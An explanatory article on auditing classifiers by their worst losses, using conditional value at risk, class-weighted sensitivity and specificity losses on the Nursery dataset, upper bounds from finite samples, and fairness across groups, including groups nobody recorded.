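# Bounding the worst losses of a classifier across groups: weighted sensitivity and specificity losses and conditional value at risk

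## What is being measured when a classifier is audited by its worst losses?

A classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into categories, such as an email into spam or not spam, a scan into one of several diagnoses, or an applicant into a rank. Developers usually judge a classifier by its average error over many cases. In an audit by worst losses, the auditor instead gives each prediction a loss from 0 to 1, based on how bad it was for the person concerned, and averages only the largest losses, for instance the worst tenth. This average is called the conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance. To assess fairness, the auditor computes it taking into account protected groups, which are groups of people who share a trait, such as sex, race or family income, that should not lead to worse treatment.

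A classifier's average loss over everyone can be low while one group's average is high. Hashimoto and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness without demographics in repeated loss minimization*, named this pattern representation disparity; an example is a speech recogniser that works well overall but poorly on minority accents. If a tenth of the users have an average loss of 0.70 and everyone else has an average of 0.20, the overall average is only 0.25. Averaging the losses separately for each group would reveal this disparity, but a group's average can still be low when most members get excellent predictions and a few get terrible ones. An audit of the tail examines the largest individual losses to find those few people.

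### From an applicant to a loss

In the 1980s the nursery schools of Ljubljana, Slovenia, had more applicants than places, and rejected families often needed an objective explanation. Officials ranked the applications with a decision model that used facts such as the parents' occupation and the family's structure and finances. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Nursery* (1997) is a dataset of 12,960 cases, with eight features each, derived from that model. The "true" rank in each case is therefore the rank the model gave, and a classifier with no errors on these data would reproduce the model's rankings without showing whether they were fair to the children.

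Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile Risk Control*, used the Nursery data to test bounds on tail losses for two groups. Each applicant in the data has a rank from 1 ("not recommended") to 5 ("special priority") and belongs to a group based on family finances, either "convenient" or "inconvenient".

A classifier for this task gives each applicant a score for every rank. Snell and colleagues report a prediction set, which contains every rank whose score reaches a chosen threshold, instead of using the simplest policy of reporting only the highest-scoring rank. Suppose the scores for ranks 1 to 5 are 0.02, 0.05, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.18. The simplest policy would report rank 4. At a threshold of 0.25, the prediction set contains ranks 3 and 4. At 0.15 it also includes rank 5, and at 0.50 it is empty.

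Sensitivity is the share of the true labels that the set includes, and specificity is the share of the false labels that it leaves out. For a prediction set $\hat{Y}$, a set of true labels $Y$ and $K$ possible labels,

$$\mathrm{Sens}=\frac{|\hat{Y}\cap Y|}{|Y|},\qquad \mathrm{Spec}=\frac{K-|Y|-|\hat{Y}\setminus Y|}{K-|Y|}.$$

In medicine, sensitivity and specificity are rates over many patients. Here they are computed for a single prediction. For an applicant with one true rank, sensitivity is 1 if the prediction includes that rank and 0 if it doesn't. Specificity is the fraction of the four false ranks that the prediction leaves out, so it can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.

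The plainest way to turn the pair into a loss is to average them and subtract from 1:

$$L=1-\tfrac{1}{2}(\mathrm{Sens}+\mathrm{Spec}).$$

If the applicant with the set {3, 4} truly belongs in rank 4, sensitivity is 1, specificity is 0.75 and the loss is 0.125. If the true rank is 5, the set misses it and contains two false ranks, so the loss is 0.75. A miss adds 0.5 to the loss and each false rank adds 0.125, so one miss counts as much as four false ranks. The loss is 0.5 for both a set of all five ranks and an empty set, so neither listing every rank nor listing none gives a low loss. Weighting sensitivity and specificity equally is a choice. In their fairness experiment, Snell and colleagues let the weight on a miss rise with the applicant's true rank.

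### The loss distribution and its tail

An auditor needs losses for people whose records weren't used to fit the classifier, because a model can fit its training cases much better than new ones. Snell and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a standard simple classifier, on 8,683 Nursery cases. They kept another 4,000 for validation and testing, half from each group, and in every trial randomly drew 500 applicants per group for validation.

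Each applicant in that sample contributes one loss, and together the losses approximate the loss distribution $F(x)$, the share of the population whose loss is at most $x$. Reading $F$ in the other direction gives the quantile function,

$$F^{-1}(p)=\inf\{x:F(x)\ge p\},$$

the smallest loss that at least a share $p$ of people do not exceed. Its value at one chosen level $\beta$ is the value at risk (VaR). CVaR is the average of the quantile function from $\beta$ up to 1:

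$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta=\frac{1}{1-\beta}\int_\beta^1 F^{-1}(p)\,dp.$$

A population of ten applicants is enough to show how these quantities differ. With $\beta=0.8$, the tail is the two applicants with the largest losses.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Losses, smallest to largest | two of 0.125, six of 0.25, two of 0.375 | eight of 0.125, two of 0.75 |
| Average loss | 0.25 | 0.25 |
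| VaR at β = 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| CVaR at β = 0.8 | 0.375 | 0.75 |

Classifier A always includes the true rank, along with one, two or three false ones. Classifier B gives eight applicants the true rank and one false one, but for the other two it misses the true rank and lists two false ones. Both classifiers have the same average loss. B is twice as bad as A by CVaR but better by VaR, because VaR is the eighth-smallest loss and doesn't depend on how large the two worst losses are. Those two losses could rise from 0.75 to 1 without changing B's VaR.

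VaR's failure to measure the size of losses past its threshold was a large part of the case for CVaR in finance. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, showed how to build investment portfolios with a low CVaR at a time when VaR was the popular measure. They defined β-VaR as the lowest amount that a portfolio's loss will not exceed with probability β, and β-CVaR as the expected loss when the loss exceeds that amount. The usual levels of β were 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99. They noted that specialists in optimisation under uncertainty had used similar measures before, and that CVaR was also called mean excess loss, mean shortfall and tail VaR. They also objected that VaR can rate a combination of two portfolios as riskier than the sum of the two separately. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, stated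 the main complaint more bluntly, writing that VaR gives "no handle on the extent of the losses" past its threshold, yet regulators had written it into their rules.

The 2002 paper matters to an audit of prediction sets because it covers discrete losses. The original treatment assumed that losses vary continuously, with no single value having positive probability. With five ranks and equal weights, a prediction-set loss can take only nine values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.125, so many people tie. If the auditor wants the average loss of the worst 25% of the ten applicants, that is two and a half people. Rockafellar and Uryasev split the probability at the boundary, so the two worst applicants count in full and the next one counts by half. The result is (0.375 + 0.375 + 0.125) / 2.5 = 0.35 for A and 0.625 for B.

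Averaging every loss at or above VaR can give the wrong value for CVaR. B's VaR is 0.125, and all ten applicants have losses at least that large, so this method gives 0.25, the average over all applicants. In a list of ten people, a tail of a tenth or less includes only the person with the largest loss, so CVaR equals that loss.

From here on, β is always the quantile level and 1 − β is the tail share, the fraction of people in the average. A CVaR at β = 0.9 covers the worst 10%, and *Performative Risk Control* (2025) describes it the same way. Notation varies across the literature. Rockafellar and Uryasev wrote β for the level in their first paper and α in their second. *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) uses α for the tail share. In *Fairness risk measures*, Williamson and Menon (2019) use α for the level when they define CVaR, then for the tail share when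 they write CVaR as an average of the largest group losses. For classifier B, the CVaR at α = 0.2 is 0.75 if α is the tail share (the worst 20% of people) and about 0.28 if α is the level (the worst 80%).

### An estimate and an upper bound

The figures in the table are exact because the ten applicants were the whole population. A real auditor wants to know about everyone the classifier will rank but has only a sample of them. With 500 applicants and β = 0.9, the estimate depends on the 50 largest losses, and another sample of 500 would give a different estimate.

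The CVaR of the sample is an estimate that may be above or below the true value. An upper bound is a higher figure, computed by a rule whose result falls below the true value in at most a fraction δ of samples. Snell and colleagues set δ, the failure probability, at 0.05. The probability 1 − δ describes the rule over repeated samples. Any one computed bound either covers the true value or does not, and the auditor cannot tell which from the sample alone.

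The ordinary average shows the idea at its simplest. If the losses are independent and lie between 0 and 1, a classical result known as Hoeffding's inequality gives the upper bound

$$\bar{X}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\bar{X}$ is the average loss in a sample of $n$ people. Take a sample average of 0.25 and δ = 0.05. With ten people the bound is about 0.64, and with 500 it is about 0.30. The formula needs no assumption about the shape of the loss distribution, and for that reason statisticians call such a bound distribution-free.

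Tails need a bound more than averages do. Fewer people inform the estimate, and the estimate also leans towards optimism. This follows from an identity at the centre of Rockafellar and Uryasev's method:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta=\min_\rho\left\{\rho+\frac{1}{1-\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(X-\rho)_+\big]\right\}.$$

Here $X$ is the loss of a random person and $(X-\rho)_+$ is the amount by which it exceeds $\rho$, or zero if it does not. VaR is a value of $\rho$ that attains the minimum. For classifier B at β = 0.8, with $\rho=0.125$, two people in ten exceed $\rho$ by 0.625, so the expected excess is 0.125. Dividing by 0.2 and adding $\rho$ gives 0.75 again. On a sample, the minimum is taken at whichever $\rho$ gives the lowest value for that sample, so the average estimate over many samples is at or below the true CVaR. An auditor who reports only the sample figure will therefore tend to understate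 the classifier's worst losses.

Snell and colleagues bound the whole quantile function without assumptions about its shape, and a bound on CVaR at any level follows from it. Others had already bounded CVaR from a finite sample. Thomas and Learned-Miller published inequalities in 2019 that *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) still treats as the state of the art, and *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) derived others that cover losses with no upper limit. Snell and colleagues added a single construction that works for the mean, VaR, CVaR and any other weighted average of quantiles, so an auditor can change the measure afterwards and keep a valid guarantee.

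Because the guarantee is so general, the bound tends to be high. According to *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (2026), the 2022 approach often overestimates the risk. A low bound is therefore good evidence that the worst losses are tolerable, but a high one may come from a bad classifier or just from a small sample.

### Auditing a classifier and training one

The auditor measures how large the worst losses of a finished classifier are, with its threshold already set. A developer can also use CVaR as a training target, adjusting the model until the worst losses on the training data are small. CVaR entered fairness research as a training target. Williamson and Menon proposed training classifiers by minimising the CVaR of the groups' average losses, and wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had applied such risk measures to fairness before. The identity above makes this training practical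 because the developer can minimise over $\rho$ and the model's parameters together. If the underlying loss is convex in those parameters (bowl-shaped, so that any local minimum is also a global minimum), the combined problem is convex as well.

CVaR at the end of training is computed on the cases used to fit the model, so a small value is not an audit result. The developer still needs to test the model on people who were not in the training data, as does an auditor who receives a model trained to minimize tail loss.

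Choosing a threshold is a milder case of the same problem. In an experiment on MS-COCO, a collection of photographs labelled with the objects in them, Snell and colleagues compared 500 thresholds for a trained image model on one validation sample and kept the one with the lowest bound. Among that many candidates, some threshold may look good by luck. They therefore divided δ = 0.05 by 500, which gives each bound a failure probability of 0.0001 and raises every bound. An auditor who fixes the threshold before looking at the sample can use the full 0.05 for one bound.

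## How do class weights decide whose errors cost most?

With equal weights, a miss costs the same whichever rank is the true one, and so does a false rank. For their fairness experiment, Snell and colleagues let both prices depend on the true rank:

$$L=(1-\mu_Y)(1-\mathrm{Spec})+\mu_Y(1-\mathrm{Sens}).$$

Here $Y$ is the true rank and $\mu_Y$ is the class weight for that rank. The paper uses weights of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 for ranks 1 to 5, so the loss penalizes a miss most heavily for a "special priority" applicant (rank 5). If all five weights are 0.5, the formula reduces to the equal-weight loss.

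The weight depends on the applicant's true rank, not on the group. Two applicants with the same true rank and the same prediction set have the same loss, even if one family's finances are "convenient" and the other's "inconvenient". A group can still have higher losses because more of its members have a heavily weighted rank.

When one of five ranks is true, missing it adds μ to the loss, and each false rank adds (1 − μ)/4. These two values determine every entry in this table.

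| Prediction set | Rank 1 (μ = 0.5) | Rank 2 (0.6) | Rank 3 (0.7) | Rank 4 (0.8) | Rank 5 (0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rank only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| True rank and one false rank | 0.125 | 0.1 | 0.075 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| All five ranks | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Empty set | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| One false rank alone | 0.625 | 0.7 | 0.775 | 0.85 | 0.925 |
| All four false ranks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

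Raising a class weight increases the loss from a miss and decreases the loss from a false rank. For a rank 1 applicant, one miss adds as much loss as four false ranks. For a rank 5 applicant, it adds as much as 36, although there are only four false ranks to list. Listing every rank for everyone therefore gives each top-rank applicant a loss of only 0.1 and each bottom-rank applicant a loss of 0.5.

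In the last row, the worst possible loss is 1 for every rank, whatever μ is, because the weight in Snell and colleagues' loss only divides a fixed total between two kinds of mistake. The weights therefore don't make top-rank applicants more important overall. A more common kind of class weight, used by Xu, Dan and colleagues (2020) in *Class-Weighted Classification*, multiplies the whole error of each class by a number, so every mistake about a rare cancer, for example, can count for more than any mistake about a common one.

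Suppose a classifier misses 20 applicants of each rank in a sample of 500, gives each of them one false rank, and classifies the other 400 correctly. At β = 0.9, the tail consists of the 50 applicants with the largest losses. These are the 20 missed applicants from rank 5, with a loss of 0.925 each, the 20 from rank 4, at 0.85 each, and 10 of the 20 from rank 3, at 0.775 each. The CVaR is the average of these losses, 0.865. The 40 missed applicants from ranks 1 and 2 do not affect it, and the classifier could miss twice as many applicants from those ranks without changing it.

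With equal weights, each of the 100 misses has a loss of 0.625, and the CVaR is also 0.625. The higher CVaR of 0.865 under unequal weights doesn't mean that the classifier is worse, because the predictions are the same. CVaRs are comparable only when they are computed with the same weights.

Top-rank misses don't always produce the largest losses. A rank 5 miss has a loss of at least 0.9, and a rank 1 applicant's loss can exceed 0.9 only if the set leaves out the true rank and contains all four false ones.

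### Which ranks belong in the set?

The auditor looks up the weight after learning the true rank, but the classifier has to choose a set before then, with only a probability for each rank. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general principle of predicting the class with the lowest expected cost, even if another class is more probable. For example, it can be rational to refuse a large credit card payment that is most likely legitimate.

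For prediction sets the calculation works one rank at a time, because the loss is a sum of separate charges. Let $p_k$ be the probability that rank $k$ is the true one. Including rank $k$ saves $\mu_k$ if it is true. If some other rank $y$ is true, including $k$ adds a false label, which costs $(1-\mu_y)/4$. The set with the lowest expected loss includes rank $k$ when

$$\mu_k\,p_k>\sum_{y\neq k}p_y\,\frac{1-\mu_y}{4}.$$

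With equal weights this becomes $0.5\,p_k>0.125\,(1-p_k)$, so the cutoff is $p_k=0.2$ for every rank. With the weights from the experiment, if an applicant can only belong in rank 5 or rank 4, rank 5 is included when $0.9\,p_5>0.05\,(1-p_5)$. This holds when $p_5$ is above about 0.053, so a 6% chance that the applicant deserves special priority is enough to include rank 5.

The applicant in the earlier example had scores of 0.02, 0.05, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.18 for ranks 1 to 5. If those scores are accurate probabilities, the equal-weight rule gives the set {3, 4}, and the weighted rule adds rank 5, which cuts the expected weighted loss from 0.27 to 0.16.

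Snell and colleagues form each set with one threshold for all ranks, which cannot reproduce the weighted rule because the rule's cutoff for a rank depends on where the rest of the probability lies. Suppose two applicants each have a 10% chance of belonging in rank 5. If the other 90% is on rank 4, the rule includes rank 5, because 0.09 is more than 0.045. If the other 90% is on rank 1, where false ranks are weighted more heavily, the rule leaves rank 5 out, because 0.09 is less than 0.1125. Even a separate threshold for each rank would include rank 5 for both applicants or for neither.

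Snell and colleagues fixed the threshold in advance in the comparison of bounds that includes the Nursery experiment, so the weights there change how much each error adds to the loss but not the predictions. Part of a high weighted CVaR may therefore come from how the sets are formed, and a developer could lower the CVaR by applying the inclusion rule to the same scores.

With two classes and a single answer, the inclusion rule becomes one cutoff. If correct predictions cost nothing, Elkan's formula says to predict class 1 when its probability is at least

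$$\frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}},$$

where $C_{FP}$ is the cost of a false positive (predicting class 1 wrongly) and $C_{FN}$ is the cost of a false negative (missing it). *Fairness On The Ground* (2021), a guide to fairness in working systems, gives the example of false positives that cost ten times as much as false negatives, which puts the cutoff at 0.91. If false negatives cost four times as much, it is 0.2.

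Using the wrong weights has a price that more data can't remove. Xu and colleagues consider a classifier that suits weights $q$ when the evaluator cares about weights $q'$. Writing $t_q$ and $t_{q'}$ for the two cutoffs and $\eta(X)$ for the true probability of class 1, they bound the permanent part of the extra loss by

$$(q'_0+q'_1)\,|t_q-t_{q'}|\;P\big(\eta(X)\text{ lies between the two cutoffs}\big).$$

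Someone with a 30% chance of being in class 1 falls below a cutoff of 0.5 but above a cutoff of 0.2. A classifier that estimates this probability exactly still makes the wrong decision for that person if it uses the wrong cutoff. If few people have probabilities between the two cutoffs, the choice of weights has little effect on the average loss.

All of this assumes that the scores are accurate probabilities. Elkan notes that naive Bayes, a simple and popular classifier, tends to give estimates too close to 0 or 1 even when it ranks cases correctly.

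The inclusion rule minimises the average loss, but a lower average doesn't guarantee a lower CVaR. Listing all five ranks for every applicant gives each a loss of 1 − μ, which is never more than 0.5 with these weights. The CVaR of this uninformative policy is therefore at most 0.5 at every level and in every group. A classifier with a CVaR of 0.7 does worse in its tail because the tail contains mostly misses, which listing every rank would prevent. An auditor can use 0.5 as a benchmark, but a developer who minimises CVaR alone may end up with sets too long to be useful.

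### Equal error rates and unequal tails

Suppose a classifier misses a fifth of the applicants of every rank in each of two groups. It gives each missed applicant one false rank and everyone else only their true rank. In group A, 20% of the applicants belong in the top rank and 80% in the bottom rank. In group B, the shares are 5% and 95%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rank members missed (loss 0.925) | 4% of the group | 1% of the group |
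| Bottom-rank members missed (loss 0.625) | 16% | 19% |
| Average loss | 0.137 | 0.128 |
| CVaR, worst tenth | 0.745 | 0.655 |
| CVaR, worst tenth, equal weights | 0.625 | 0.625 |

In group A, the worst tenth is the 4% of the group with a loss of 0.925 and another 6% with a loss of 0.625, which average 0.745. In group B, it is 1% at 0.925 and 9% at 0.625, which average 0.655. The CVaRs therefore differ by 0.09, ten times the 0.009 difference between the whole-group averages, because every missed top-rank applicant is in the tail and the tail is a tenth of the group.

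The size of the gap also depends on the tail share. For the worst 4%, the CVaRs are 0.925 and 0.70. For the worst 1%, both are 0.925, because each group has enough missed top-rank members to fill the tail. If the predictions stay the same but the two weights are reversed, so that a miss at the bottom rank gets the larger weight, both CVaRs are 0.925 for the worst 10%.

The gap of 0.09 arguably reveals a harm. If "special priority" marks the families who most need a place, then failing to recognise one of them is a serious error. It happens to 4% of group A and 1% of group B, so a family in group A faces four times the risk. Equal weights hide this difference because they count a missed priority case the same as a missed "not recommended" case. An audit of the worst outcomes should show it.

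One argument for calling the gap in CVaR an artefact is that the classifier treats applicants of the same rank identically in both groups, with a miss rate of one fifth everywhere. The groups differ only in the share of members in each rank, and the weights turn that difference into a difference in CVaR. Removing the gap by changing how the classifier treats group A would mean giving top-rank applicants in A better predictions than those in B.

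Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show how to check how much of a gap comes from the class mix. They study cases with two classes, and use "label shift" to mean that groups differ in how common each class is but members of the same class have the same distribution of features in every group. They reweight the whole population to match one group's class mix, then compare the result with that group's actual performance. They do this for averages, but in the example it also works for CVaR. The reweighted population has a CVaR of 0.745 when matched to A and 0.655 when matched to B. These are the same as the groups' own CVaRs, so the class mix explains the entire gap.

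That result shows only that the classifier treats applicants of the same rank alike in both groups. Pfohl and colleagues warn that their adjusted comparisons can mislead when a model fits the data poorly. Suppose a better classifier could recognise every top-rank applicant. The present one would still pass the check, because it misclassifies top-rank applicants at the same rate in both groups, but group A would still suffer more from its avoidable errors. In Pfohl and colleagues' simulations, matching the class mix removed the differences only under label shift, and only when the model didn't use group membership as an input.

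The class mix can also hide a classifier's worse performance on one group. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, examined scores that predict whether a patient will die in hospital. The scores looked noticeably better for African American patients than for Caucasian patients on a standard measure of how well they rank patients by risk. At equal death rates, though, the scores were consistently less accurate for African American patients, and the observed difference in accuracy came entirely from the difference in death rates. Flores and colleagues caution that the sample was too small to generalise from, as only about a tenth of the patients were African American and about a tenth of all patients died.

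An auditor of the nursery example should therefore report each group's CVaR twice, once as it is and once at a matched class mix. The first figure describes how bad the worst outcomes are for people in the group, and the second isolates how much of the difference between groups comes from the classifier. If the gap disappears at a matched mix, the auditor should examine the labels next. The decision model behind them used family finances and may have ranked the two groups differently, and reweighting by rank cannot show whether that was justified.

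### Who should set the weights?

Snell and colleagues present the weights as "user flexibility". For example, a school might prefer to be "more sensitive towards detecting good students", and they chose the five weights to demonstrate this option. The example fits the Nursery data loosely, because the top rank marks a strong claim to a place and is weak evidence of the child's ability.

It also lets the school decide how much each error matters. When a school overlooks a promising pupil, the school loses the pupil and the child loses a place, and these losses could deserve different weights. The loss from a false rank is even harder to assign to one person. If the set for a "not recommended" applicant also contains "special priority", that applicant may gain from the mistake while another family loses the place, yet the formula counts the loss as the applicant's. A CVaR computed this way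 averages the losses from the worst predictions, which may not show how the worst-off people fare.

*Fairness On The Ground* draws the same distinction. In cancer treatment, both kinds of error harm the patient, which makes it easier to agree on a policy. When a platform filters posts for quality, a false positive mainly hurts the publisher, and a false negative hurts the reader who sees the post. The guide treats ranking their interests as a product and policy decision. It also considers penalties that vary by group. In criminal justice, designers might penalize false positives more heavily for groups whose members face harsher treatment later for having been in prison. Class weights can't vary by group in this way because they depend only on the true class.

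Even a single decision-maker can get the costs wrong. The German credit data, a standard collection of loan applications, come with a cost of 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 for either correct decision. Elkan shows that these costs are inconsistent. Refusing an applicant leaves the bank's cash unchanged, so it should cost the same whether or not the applicant would have repaid. The profit of 1 should instead count as a benefit of lending to someone who repays. If the bank lends to one customer who repays and one who defaults, and refuses one of each kind, it ends up 4 worse off. Four loans that are repaid leave it 4 better off, a difference of 8. The published costs for these two cases are 6 and 0, a difference of only 6.

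This mistake does not affect the decision on a loan, because under both versions lending is better when repayment is more than five times as likely as default. It does affect the tail, because CVaR compares losses between people. Refusing a good customer is worse than refusing a bad one under the published costs, although the bank's cash is the same in both cases. Whoever sets the weights for the Nursery loss also accepts its baseline, which is 0 for the exact set and 1 for the worst set at every rank. Adding 0.2 to the loss of every rank 5 applicant would leave the best set for each applicant unchanged, but it would bring different people into the tail.

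Philosophers of science have debated whether technical experts should set error costs. Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, argues that these costs can't be determined from the data and that modellers must make social value judgements to set them. A bank that prizes growth will assign a higher cost to refusing a good customer than to accepting a bad one, and a bank that prizes security will do the reverse, so the two would train different models on the same data. Karaca wants modellers to base the costs on the risks that the intended users can bear.

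The philosopher Richard Jeffrey took the opposing view in a 1956 argument that Karaca discusses. He held that scientists should supply probabilities and let the people who will use the results or live with them judge how bad each error would be. A doctor deciding whether to give a child a polio vaccine and a vet deciding whether to give it to a monkey need the same probability that the vaccine is safe, but they risk different harms. Sterkenburg (2025), in *Values in machine learning*, finds some of the arguments that learning algorithms must contain value judgements "too quick", but agrees that such judgements inevitably enter in practice.

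An audit can follow much of Jeffrey's division of labour. Elkan recommends training a classifier on the data as they are and applying the costs afterwards, when turning its probabilities into decisions. An auditor can likewise take one file of predictions and true ranks and compute the losses under the school's weights, the parents' weights and equal weights. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) make a related case for judging forecasts over a range of cutoffs and class frequencies. They found that papers at major machine learning conferences mostly report results at a fixed cutoff or only for the top-scoring cases. The auditor should choose the list of weightings before seeing any losses, since picking a favourable one afterwards would invalidate the guarantee. Xu and colleagues go further and take the worst case over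 a whole set of weightings.

Researchers often don't address this question. *Toward a Fairness-Aware Scoring System for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021) tests its method on the German credit data with false negatives weighted four times as heavily as false positives, a ratio "set arbitrarily". An arbitrary ratio is reasonable for testing an algorithm, but it would be a poor basis for telling a lender that its worst treatment of some group is acceptable.

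One could ask the people affected, but they don't all want the same thing. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models* (2025) surveyed 837 people about a job-matching system. Most were in clusters that clearly preferred a performance measure such as specificity or precision, while smaller clusters favoured fairness measures. Someone who cares most about specificity would want a low μ. In *I think this is fair* (2025), people without technical training chose different measures for different protected traits, sometimes wanted to combine measures, and set strict but varied limits on how much unfairness they would accept. *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026) criticises most studies for letting people choose only from existing measures, when many would rather define their own.

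Class weights are simple enough to ask people about. If someone thinks that missing one applicant's true rank is as bad as giving $m$ applicants one needless extra rank each, the matching weight is $\mu=m/(m+4)$, so $m=4$ gives 0.5 and $m=36$ gives 0.9. To defend a top weight of 0.9, a school would need to explain why missing one applicant's true rank is as bad as giving 36 applicants a needless extra rank. Software can also infer costs from a person's choices between options. *Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation* (2025) proposes an algorithm for this, which recovered the right answer on synthetic data, but leaves tests on real data to later work.

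All the Nursery weightings count a miss at least as heavily as listing every false rank. They would be unsuitable where false alarms cause the main harm. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) gives the example of COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, which had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants than for white ones. A false positive there can mean unjust detention. In Britain, 23,000 families wrongly lost their child benefit in an anti-fraud scheme that relied on data falsely showing that they had emigrated. According to Morning Star's *HMRC scheme that wrongly cut child benefits did not ‘adequately consider’ impact*, the National Audit Office found that officials had also removed checks against payroll records. The scheme matched records rather than using a trained classifier, but a classifier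 that flagged the same families would have done them the same harm.

The weighted loss can't express this harm if there are only two labels and the system must choose one. Calling a resident family "emigrated" misses the true label, which adds μ to the loss, and predicts the only false one, which adds 1 − μ, so the loss is 1 for any μ. Calling an emigrated family "resident" also gives a loss of 1. To penalize the false alarm more, the auditor needs a multiplier on the whole class, as in Xu and colleagues' weighting, or a full cost matrix like Elkan's.

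With five grades of suspicion, setting μ to 0.1 for innocent families makes the penalty 0.225 for each false grade and only 0.1 for leaving out the true grade. But "slightly suspicious" would carry the same penalty as "certain fraud", because specificity counts false labels without regard to their severity. If officials stop payments only at the highest grade, the auditor should give that grade its own penalty.

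## Why does the average of the largest losses describe a worst-off subpopulation?

The class weights set the size of each loss, and CVaR averages the largest losses. This average is useful in a fairness audit because it is also the highest average loss that any group above a certain size can have, whether or not anyone has recorded who belongs to the group.

Rockafellar and Uryasev's identity gives CVaR as the minimum of $\rho+\mathbb{E}[(X-\rho)_+]/(1-\beta)$ over all values of $\rho$. CVaR is also a maximum, in what is known as the dual form:

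$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta=\max_{G:\;P(G)\ge 1-\beta}\mathbb{E}[X\mid G],$$

where $G$ ranges over every subpopulation that makes up at least a share 1 − β of the whole.

Among all groups that contain at least a tenth of the population, the tenth with the largest losses has the highest average loss, because adding anyone else cannot raise the average. That average is the CVaR at β = 0.9. If several people tie at the boundary, the group may include a fraction of a person, as in Rockafellar and Uryasev's treatment of discrete losses. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) expresses the same idea with weights. CVaR is the largest weighted average loss possible when each of $n$ people has a weight between 0 and $1/((1-\beta)n)$ and the weights add up to 1. With 500 applicants and β = 0.9, nobody's weight can exceed 1/50, so at least 50 people must have positive weight.

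### Groups that nobody recorded

A short proof shows why CVaR limits every large group's average. Let $G$ be a group with a share $g\ge 1-\beta$ of the population, and let $\rho$ be any number. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid G]\;\le\;\rho+\mathbb{E}\big[(X-\rho)_+\mid G\big]\;\le\;\rho+\frac{1}{g}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(X-\rho)_+\big]\;\le\;\rho+\frac{1}{1-\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(X-\rho)_+\big].$$

The first step holds because a loss is never more than ρ plus its excess over ρ. The second holds because the group's excesses are only part of the population's total, and the third because $g$ is at least 1 − β. The inequality holds for every ρ, including the one that minimises the right-hand side, and that minimum is CVaR.

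The proof does not depend on who belongs to $G$. If the CVaR at β = 0.9 is 0.3, the average loss is at most 0.3 for girls, for families with "inconvenient" finances, and for girls from such families, as long as each group makes up at least a tenth of the applicants. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) notes that the result also holds when many people have the same loss, as in the Nursery experiment.

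Auditors often can't compute group averages directly. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, note that US lenders may not ask loan applicants about race except to show that they comply with anti-discrimination rules. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, write that European data protection law restricts collecting data on ethnic origin, religion and political opinions, and that many people prefer not to answer. On Meta, only 14% of teenage users share a complete profile.

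An audit may not reliably identify the worst-off group even when everyone's race and sex are known. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, had these data when auditing models that predict income, employment and similar outcomes from US survey data. Rerunning an audit with a new random seed, which also changed the sampled records, produced a different worst-off combination of race and sex in about 58% of comparisons. A bound on CVaR covers whichever group is worst off, if the group is large enough.

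The auditor still has to know roughly what share of the population the smallest group of interest makes up, since the tail share must not exceed it. Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Alpha and Prejudice*, show how to estimate this share without learning for certain who belongs to the group. Each person privately flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the person flips again and claims to be a member if the second flip is heads and a non-member if it is tails. Members therefore say yes three quarters of the time and non-members a quarter of the time, so if a share $y$ say yes, the group's estimated share is $2y-\tfrac12$. If 35% say yes, the estimate is 20%. With 500 respondents, its standard error is about four percentage points, so a cautious auditor would pick a tail share well below 20%.

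The guarantee fails for groups smaller than the tail share. Suppose 2% of people have a loss of 1 and everyone else has a loss of 0. At a tail share of 10%, the tail contains these people and another 8% of people with no loss, so CVaR is only 0.2 although the small group's average is 1. A group with a share $g$ below 1 − β is only guaranteed an average loss of at most $(1-\beta)/g$ times CVaR, because its total loss can't exceed the total in the tail. With a CVaR of 0.4 at a tail share of 10%, the limit for a group of 5% is 0.8. For a group of 4% or less, the limit is 1 or more, so it doesn't constrain the group's average loss.

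A smaller tail share would protect smaller groups but would require a larger sample. According to *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, the sample needed for a given accuracy can grow in proportion to one over the tail share, so moving from the worst 10% to the worst 2% can take five times as many people.

### When every error has the same size

Many audits simply give a prediction a loss of 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. For this zero-one loss and a deterministic classifier, meaning one that always gives the same answer to the same input, Zhai and colleagues show that

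$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta=\min\left\{1,\;\frac{\text{error rate}}{1-\beta}\right\}.$$

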